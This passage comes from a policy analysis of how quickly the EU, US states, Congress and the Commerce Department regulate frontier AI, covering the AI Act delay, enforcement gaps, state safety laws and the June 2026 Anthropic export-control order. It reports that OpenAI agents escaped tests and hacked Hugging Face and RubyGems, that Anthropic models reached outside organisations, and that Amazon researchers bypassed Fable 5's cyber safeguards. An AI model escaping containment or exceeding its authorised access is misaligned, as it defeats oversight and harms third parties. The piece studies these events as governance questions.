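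In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she opposed a delay and wanted the standards ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed on 29 June 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the deadline it postponed.

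| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, for example toys or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
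| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Under the new timetable, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them. The Commission originally wanted to tie the postponement to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law instead sets fixed dates that companies can plan around, but the standards may not be finished in time.

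Eight months is fast for the EU, but it is weak evidence that Parliament and the Council can legislate quickly under a deadline, because a postponement is an unusually easy kind of law. Many companies and governments wanted it, and it doesn't require anybody to hire an inspector or redesign a product. A better sign of speed is that legislators used the same package to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Few people would publicly oppose such a ban, though, whereas rules for frontier models divided governments and companies in 2023.

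The Omnibus also suggests that legislators could have passed a narrower law in 2022 and amended it once ChatGPT appeared. If an amendment proposed in early 2023 had moved as fast as the Omnibus, general-purpose models would have been under EU rules by the end of that year. It would probably have taken longer, though, because it would have been contested, while the Omnibus was easy to pass.

### Missing authorities

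Enforcement also depends on institutions that did not exist when the Act passed. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, and each member state had to designate one by August 2025. In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of the 27 states had still not completed this step. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not designated an authority, and ten other governments had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval, according to the Greek site ot.gr, which relayed reporting by Politico. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal procedures against them.

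In those countries, there may be no authority with full powers to investigate a local company suspected of using a banned AI system. The EU can still supervise OpenAI and Anthropic, because the AI Office is responsible for their models, but that office is short of staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare, a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

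On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel had two months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### From general questions to the summer's incidents

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the European Commission could not enforce. The Commission says that the AI Office used the year to receive information and hold technical dialogues with providers, most of whom had signed a code of practice setting out how to comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach in this period very cooperative. His firm represents such providers, so he saw it from their side.

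The weakness of a duty without enforcement powers became clear in May 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

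Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand answers and documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Providers who ignore a request or give misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first formal information requests. Mätzler gives 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, saying it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

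Mondaq reports that the AI Office asked those companies, more than 30 in all, about copyright and about the training-data summaries that they had failed to publish. Most were not suspected of losing control of their agents. Mondaq describes a separate set of requests, in which the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. That question bears on the July hacks, but a regulator could have asked it even if they had never happened.

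It is harder to establish when the questions about the incidents themselves were asked. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, said that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by both companies to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests. The Next Web could not verify this, and noted that Virkkunen had named no company in her speech in Dublin that day. She listed the same topics as in August.

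In November, she told four journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the general requests and that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents "last Friday" (6 November), as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. In December, unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission had contacted both companies in October about the incidents.

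The general requests most likely came on 24 August and the incident questions on 6 November, since the responsible commissioner gave the November date on the record within days of the event. The October reports may refer to the August requests or to a less formal approach before the November questions.

The AI Office's November questions were basic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture. In her view, the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents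 have been doing.

So the notice stage was still incomplete almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Faster legislation could have given the Commission the right to request information sooner, but the developers could not have provided facts they did not have.

### Models that nobody has released

Even with complete facts, the Commission would face a legal problem because the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act is largely product law. Its duties apply to placing a product on the market or putting it into service, and it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that developing and testing a model clearly fall outside the Act. He called it a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes a test.

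The Commission told Soares in a written statement that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. An official who spoke anonymously to Euronews took a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

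The narrower position is easier to defend politically because it leaves ordinary research alone, but it would let the AI Office act only after a test had gone wrong, and only if the harm reached Europe. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for lawmakers to want to regulate escapes, but it is weaker as a legal argument, because a court will ask what the words of the Act cover. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this.

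The European Commission says in its published answers about the Act that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models. If the model that escaped was a later stage of one that Europeans already used, the Commission could therefore argue that the duties applied to it all along. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had never released any version.

Bloomberg's sources mention another route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute would then be whether the company had managed its risks properly, and the Commission would not need to show that an escaped agent was a product on the market. It would still have to show that the duty to manage risk begins before release, so this route depends on the lifecycle reading.

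Scannell argues that the gap exists because the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. They settled the text in December 2023, when the best models could not have carried out such attacks. The Commission can update the compute threshold by delegated act, but this gap concerns the basic event that triggers the law, and only a court or the legislature can settle that for certain.

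### Proceedings, and a summit in Dublin

In December 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company broke the law. It could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

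On Friday 13 November, four years after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of the 27 EU governments discussed AI at a summit for the first time, in Dublin. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who estimates a 10–20% chance that it causes human extinction in the coming decades, and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on his way in that there were far more important things, meaning who should represent the EU in peace talks over Ukraine. The conversation soon returned to Ukraine, according to a Politico report relayed by ot.gr. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said they would come back to AI in three months.

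European governments had reached the notice stage by the time their ministers approved the AI Act, two years before the Dublin meeting. The meeting suggests that the leaders had to divide their attention between AI and a war, and only they could, for instance, give the AI Office more staff or press 16 governments to appoint their authorities. An open letter from three civil-society groups had asked the leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if the information requests failed.

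### Powers three weeks after the attack

Defenders of the Act can reply that this slowness mattered less than it seems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, and the Commission's powers began three weeks later. Within six weeks of the attack, the AI Office had sent binding requests to the developers of the most advanced models. If the EU had started drafting a law in July 2026, a first-reading procedure of average length would have ended in January 2028. By committing in advance, the EU saved about a year and a half of legislating, and probably more, given how long the Act itself took.

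That is an advantage, but the timing was luck, because legislators had fixed the start date of the Commission's powers two years earlier. If the attack had come in July 2025, the Commission would have waited more than a year for those powers. The RubyGems incident came less than three months before the powers began, and OpenAI did not file the required report on it.

The enforcement powers also began after the harm, so the duties that had applied since August 2025 are a fairer test of prevention. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code of practice and committed to reducing systemic risks, but the agents still got out. This doesn't prove the duties were useless, because they may have prevented other incidents that nobody heard about, and without enforcement they were weaker than legislators intended. But the reply supports crediting the Act only with a quick start to the investigation.

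It is also unclear whether the strongest measures suit the problem. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, run its own evaluations and have dangerous models withdrawn, but that it needs political backing and expertise. Withdrawal works for a product that Europeans are using, but it does not stop a company from testing an unreleased model on its own computers in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the fault. Fines of up to 3% of turnover might persuade developers to take such precautions, but the AI Office would first have to win the argument over testing.

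The three-month window from the last section, counted from the attack, would have closed in mid-October. By then the AI Office had sent its general requests, and the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting of the European Commission's experts on loss of control. The AI Office had probably not yet asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, and it had not imposed any restrictions. Most of that delay came after the Act and its powers had taken effect. The AI Office spent the time collecting facts that the companies had not supplied and working out whether the law covered a model that was being tested. Legislators could have settled that legal question in advance only if they had foreseen it.

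## US state laws and the bills before Congress

California placed binding duties on frontier developers less than 12 months after a legislator introduced the bill. The EU took 51 months to get from its proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, despite several proposals. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Washington dealt with the same few companies, so their different speeds help show how much delay comes from procedure and how much from disagreement.

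### California's veto and second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that his office wrote that the bill fell short of a flexible, comprehensive solution, and that Newsom warned it could give the public a false sense of security.

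A narrower bill, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025. The legislature passed it in September (Plural, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Most duties began on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general enforce civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

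California took 23 months to get from SB 1047 to a binding duty. It is hard to say whether the extra year improved the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), notes that SB 53 drew on a June 2025 report by a state working group on AI policy, which legislators did not have in 2024. It also notes that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 amid industry opposition, and calls SB 53 pared back. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because the advice was better, because the bill demanded less, or both.

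### New York and Illinois borrow the text

New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. New York governors can sign a bill in return for a promise that legislators will amend it afterwards. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026), the amended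 version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois moved faster still, although the official record of SB 315 begins in January 2025. The bill was then a technical change to a law on predatory loans. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the entire text with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both chambers had approved it by 29 May, 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A fairer starting point for measuring its speed is 3 February 2026, when legislators introduced an earlier bill with the same name, listed in BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

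The table separates the time legislators and governors spent deciding from the time they built in before a law applied.

| Law | Deciding | Built-in wait | Total | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost 9 months | 3 months | Almost 12 months | About 3 |
| New York RAISE Act, counted from the June 2025 vote | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | About 4.5 |
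| Illinois SB 315, disclosure and whistleblower duties | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months | 2.7 |
| Illinois SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | 5 months | 18 months | 23 months | 5.7 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 39 months | 12 months | 51 months | 12.8 |

Illinois delays its audit requirement for more than three times as long as legislators spent deliberating. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes and align them with those for California and New York. Auditors also need time to prepare, because no state had previously required independent audits of frontier developers. Both groups would have had to do this work even if the legislature had voted sooner.

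California's other two laws, which Newsom signed in 2026, may shorten this kind of wait. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, more than 22 months later. Its framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and places no new duty on developers. But if California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a register of auditors to carry them out.

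Borrowing a text clearly saved time. By July 2026 the three states' laws were similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. But the states also share the mistakes in that text. All three laws rely heavily on developers to describe their own safety plans and report their own incidents, which is easier to legislate than a power to stop a dangerous model.

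California acted quickly, but its first law left stronger powers for later. The law's duties had applied for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and did not prevent the attack. Kornbluh writes that a report Newsom commissioned has since proposed that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers, and that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down.

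### The bills in Washington

Members of Congress have proposed everything from incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The five proposals below cover most of that range.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main requirement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | Developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department | Introduced June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Risk plans, incident reports and independent review | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to committee |
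| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their models | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Safety frameworks, testing and incident reports | Outline published 19 November 2026, bill not yet introduced |

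Under the incident-reporting bill, a developer would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week, according to a letter from ten House members described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. With that delay, the bill's deadlines would have allowed the report to reach the department two weeks after the attack, and congressional leaders two days later. The European Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been almost four months afterwards.

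The Kill Switch bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The SAFE AI outline also includes emergency powers, along with civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Kornbluh adds that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. This would partly close the gap at issue in the EU, where lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, but it might not cover a model that escapes during its first tests.

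The bill from Sanders and Casar goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill faces long odds in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures.

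### Full calendars and real disagreement

Some of the delay in Washington is procedural. In June 2026 representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a November hearing on the safety provisions, which had become the FRONTIER Act, and a December vote on a combined bill. More than 100 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards.

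The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but committees have to begin again, which will cause another delay.

Procedure can't fully explain why Congress has been slow. In May 2025 it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets sexual images published without consent. Few people would publicly oppose that law or the EU's similar ban. Federal drafters also have a model for a frontier AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the June draft incorporated many provisions from the three states' laws. Illinois adopted a borrowed text in 18 days, so Congress could presumably have moved faster if its members had agreed on what they wanted.

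They disagree most openly about whether federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, says the Act's sponsors narrowed pre-emption to three specific functions. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer instead want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Six more months in committee would not settle this, because a developer that wants one national rule and a state that wants to go further cannot both get what they want.

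Industry is also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for compulsory outside testing and the power to block unsafe models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 813* (2026). Yet Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who checked their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft after critics objected. Trade associations had opposed SB 813 in California, even though its framework is voluntary. Pritzker, quoted in the Springfield Business Journal, blames such interests for the lack of a federal law and says many in Washington are captive to them. He is a Democrat criticising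 a Republican government, so his explanation is partisan, but the rewriting of New York's bill shows that industry pressure can work on Democrats too.

President Trump is the largest obstacle to federal legislation. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He has also favoured letting companies police themselves, as in that month's voluntary White House accord. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law.

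Disagreement therefore explains more of the delay in Congress than procedure does. Time still matters, because it gives people a chance to change their minds. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, told AP that a more engaged public and the new state laws had made her more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year earlier. According to the commentary on the FRONTIER Act, support for oversight also grew within a single week in July. A faster takeoff would leave less time for such shifts before legislators had to act. This supports the lag argument's claim that coordination becomes more likely to fail, although the time is needed mainly to persuade people.

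### Rules that take effect when an agency is late

A law can stall after it passes if an agency has to fill in the details. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Moran's incident-reporting bill could face the same problem, since the Commerce Department would first have to decide which models the bill covers.

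Senator Mark Kelly's plan is meant to limit that delay. Federal agencies responsible for standards, defence, intelligence and health, along with the national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kornbluh compares them to the biosafety levels that set how laboratories must handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish their standards. After that, regulators could place each new model in an existing level without waiting for a new law.

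A six-month deadline is only a target if nothing happens when an agency misses it. Congress faced this problem in the hazardous-waste law that Kornbluh takes as her model. In 1976 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on such waste by 1978, but the main rules came out in 1980. So in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984, Congress set consequences for missing deadlines.

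The amendments banned untreated solvents and dioxin-containing wastes from landfills from November 1986, whether or not the EPA had set treatment standards for them. The EPA then had to set standards for the remaining listed wastes in three batches, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. If it missed either of the first two dates, companies could still bury the waste, but only under tighter conditions. From 8 May 1990, they could not put any listed waste into the ground if it still lacked a standard.

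The EPA issued its rule on solvents and dioxins in time. It left some of the 1988 batch without standards, which triggered the tighter conditions, but it finished the remaining standards in May 1990 as the full ban took effect. The same amendments gave the EPA six months to decide on each waste it listed after 1984, without any automatic ban. The EPA fell behind on those decisions, and an environmental group took it to court. This is unusually good evidence for defaults, because one agency was making similar decisions under one law and kept closer to its deadlines where missing them had automatic consequences. The test is imperfect because the automatic bans may have worked partly by drawing staff away from other work.

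They also made the EPA more punctual, but it was still slow. The last standards came five and a half years after Congress acted, which is long enough for more than 16 doublings at one every four months. An AI law would need much shorter deadlines and a default that legislators could write without knowing what the agency would decide. "Do not bury it" met that second condition. "Do not release a model that nobody outside the company has tested" might too. Developers would lose money each week that the testers were late, which would make the rule both effective and controversial.

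The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which a federal centre would test every frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but understaffing the agency would be enough to weaken the rule. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

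The Sanders–Casar bill would do the opposite by keeping development paused until the new department was ready. Companies would then have a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly. But a government hostile to AI could prolong the pause by doing nothing, and a mistaken pause would do much more harm than a temporary ban on burying one kind of waste. Any default also needs someone to enforce it. Kornbluh would let citizens and state attorneys general sue, so that enforcement did not depend entirely on officials the president can dismiss.

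### The value of waiting

All these designs are based on the assumption that legislators should act early. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that with a new technology they should often wait, even when law is falling further behind it. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. If a company can build a factory now or next year, the right to decide later is valuable because the company will know more about demand by then. A regulator keeps a similar option by not regulating yet, so the full value of a new rule includes its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate benefits.

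Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because the federal government already had more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer-protection and product-recall powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, which supports his view that older powers can be used quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that laws written for other purposes build up a "regulatory debt", and that legal scholars consider such presidential action less transparent and less stable than a statute.

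The AI Act's outdated first draft and postponed rules give Rinehart some support. But his argument holds only if the option still has value when legislators use it. Under the window test, the wait plus the decision cycle must fit within the response window.

A legislature as quick as California was with SB 53 has a cycle of 12 months. If the response window is four years, the legislature can wait a year to learn more and still finish two years early. If the window is 18 months, it can finish in time by starting at once, but not if it waits a year.

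Nobody knows how long the window will stay open, so legislators have to weigh the chance of a bad rule against the chance of a late one. Suppose a good rule is worth 10 units, a bad one does 3 units of harm, and a rule written now has a 60% chance of being good. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. If another year would reveal the right rule for certain, waiting is worth 10 times the probability that the window is still open when the rule takes effect, so waiting is better only if that probability exceeds 48%. If a bad rule would do 10 units of harm, acting now is worth only 2, and waiting is better whenever the probability exceeds 20%. Harm done during the extra year would count against waiting, and so would the chance to correct a bad early rule easily.

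Rinehart's case for waiting is therefore strongest for rules that would be harmful if wrong and hard to reverse, and weakest when there may be little time to act. It also depends on legislators learning something while they wait. Most of the evidence from the summer of 2026 came from the companies whose models had escaped. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Legislators who accept that have good reason to require incident reports and outside audits early, because these would supply the evidence they are waiting for.

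## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in a single evening, three days after their release. Congress was still working on its first frontier AI law. The department lifted the order 18 days later. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that governments cannot act on AI within months, but it is much weaker evidence that they can decide well at that speed or coordinate several companies this way.

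### Three weeks in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's protections against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted US officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

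| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | −7 | The White House issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI developers |
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 3 | A Commerce Department letter requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, and Anthropic disables both |
| 16 June | 7 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
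| 23 June | 14 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | 17 | Commerce lets "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | 21 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 22 | Anthropic restores access |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

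Restoring access took much longer. Anthropic's executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while its engineers trained a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

OpenAI had received no such letter, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners that the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe this as one of the Anthropic order's effects on the industry. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government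 picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its regulations require one if a company knows that an export is intended for military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can extend this requirement to a company that knows of no such use by notifying it that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of being used that way. The Bureau refuses licence applications by default.

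Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it imposes the licence requirement immediately, without notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and answers public comments before finalizing it. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

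Lutnick could therefore act alone under an existing law. He had to address only one company, and Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled, so it could comply within hours. Nobody could have recalled a model that users had already downloaded to their own computers. The notice stage was also short, because Amazon had the skill to find the weakness and its chief executive could reach senior officials.

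Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security had done the slow work years earlier. Congress passed the statute in August 2018, and the Bureau issued controls on military intelligence 29 months later, in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The power was an advance commitment, but its drafters had not designed it for deciding who may use an AI model.

### How long an ordinary rule takes

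The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the usual rulemaking process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The 16 rules it reviewed took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Towns (2009), a letter to the White House budget director, gives the averages for individual agencies in that review. The Securities and Exchange Commission took about one year, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven.

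Other counts are lower. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average rose to 4.4 years when an agency gave the public advance notice that it was considering such a rule, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months and argues that excessive delay is a problem of particular agencies. Part of the gap is probably because Public Citizen counts from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda, while Cato appears to count from the formal proposal.

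| Process | Duration | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order, from the models' launch to the lifting of the controls | 3 weeks | 0.2 |
| Median rule, Cato Institute | 13 months | 3.3 |
| Average rule with large economic effects, Public Citizen | 2.5 years | 7.5 |
| Average of 16 rules, GAO | 4 years | 12 |
| Average FDA rule in GAO's review | 7 years | 21 |

Even by Cato's figures, an ordinary rule takes more than 18 times as long as the whole June episode. But a rule usually binds an entire industry for years, whereas this order required one company to stop offering two products. Agencies can also make rules faster by skipping the published proposal in certain circumstances, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) explains.

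### A disputed power and unpublished reasons

It is doubtful that Commerce had the authority it claimed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that Anthropic exports nothing when someone abroad sends Fable a prompt and reads the answer. The regulations do treat "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user never receives the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its source code.

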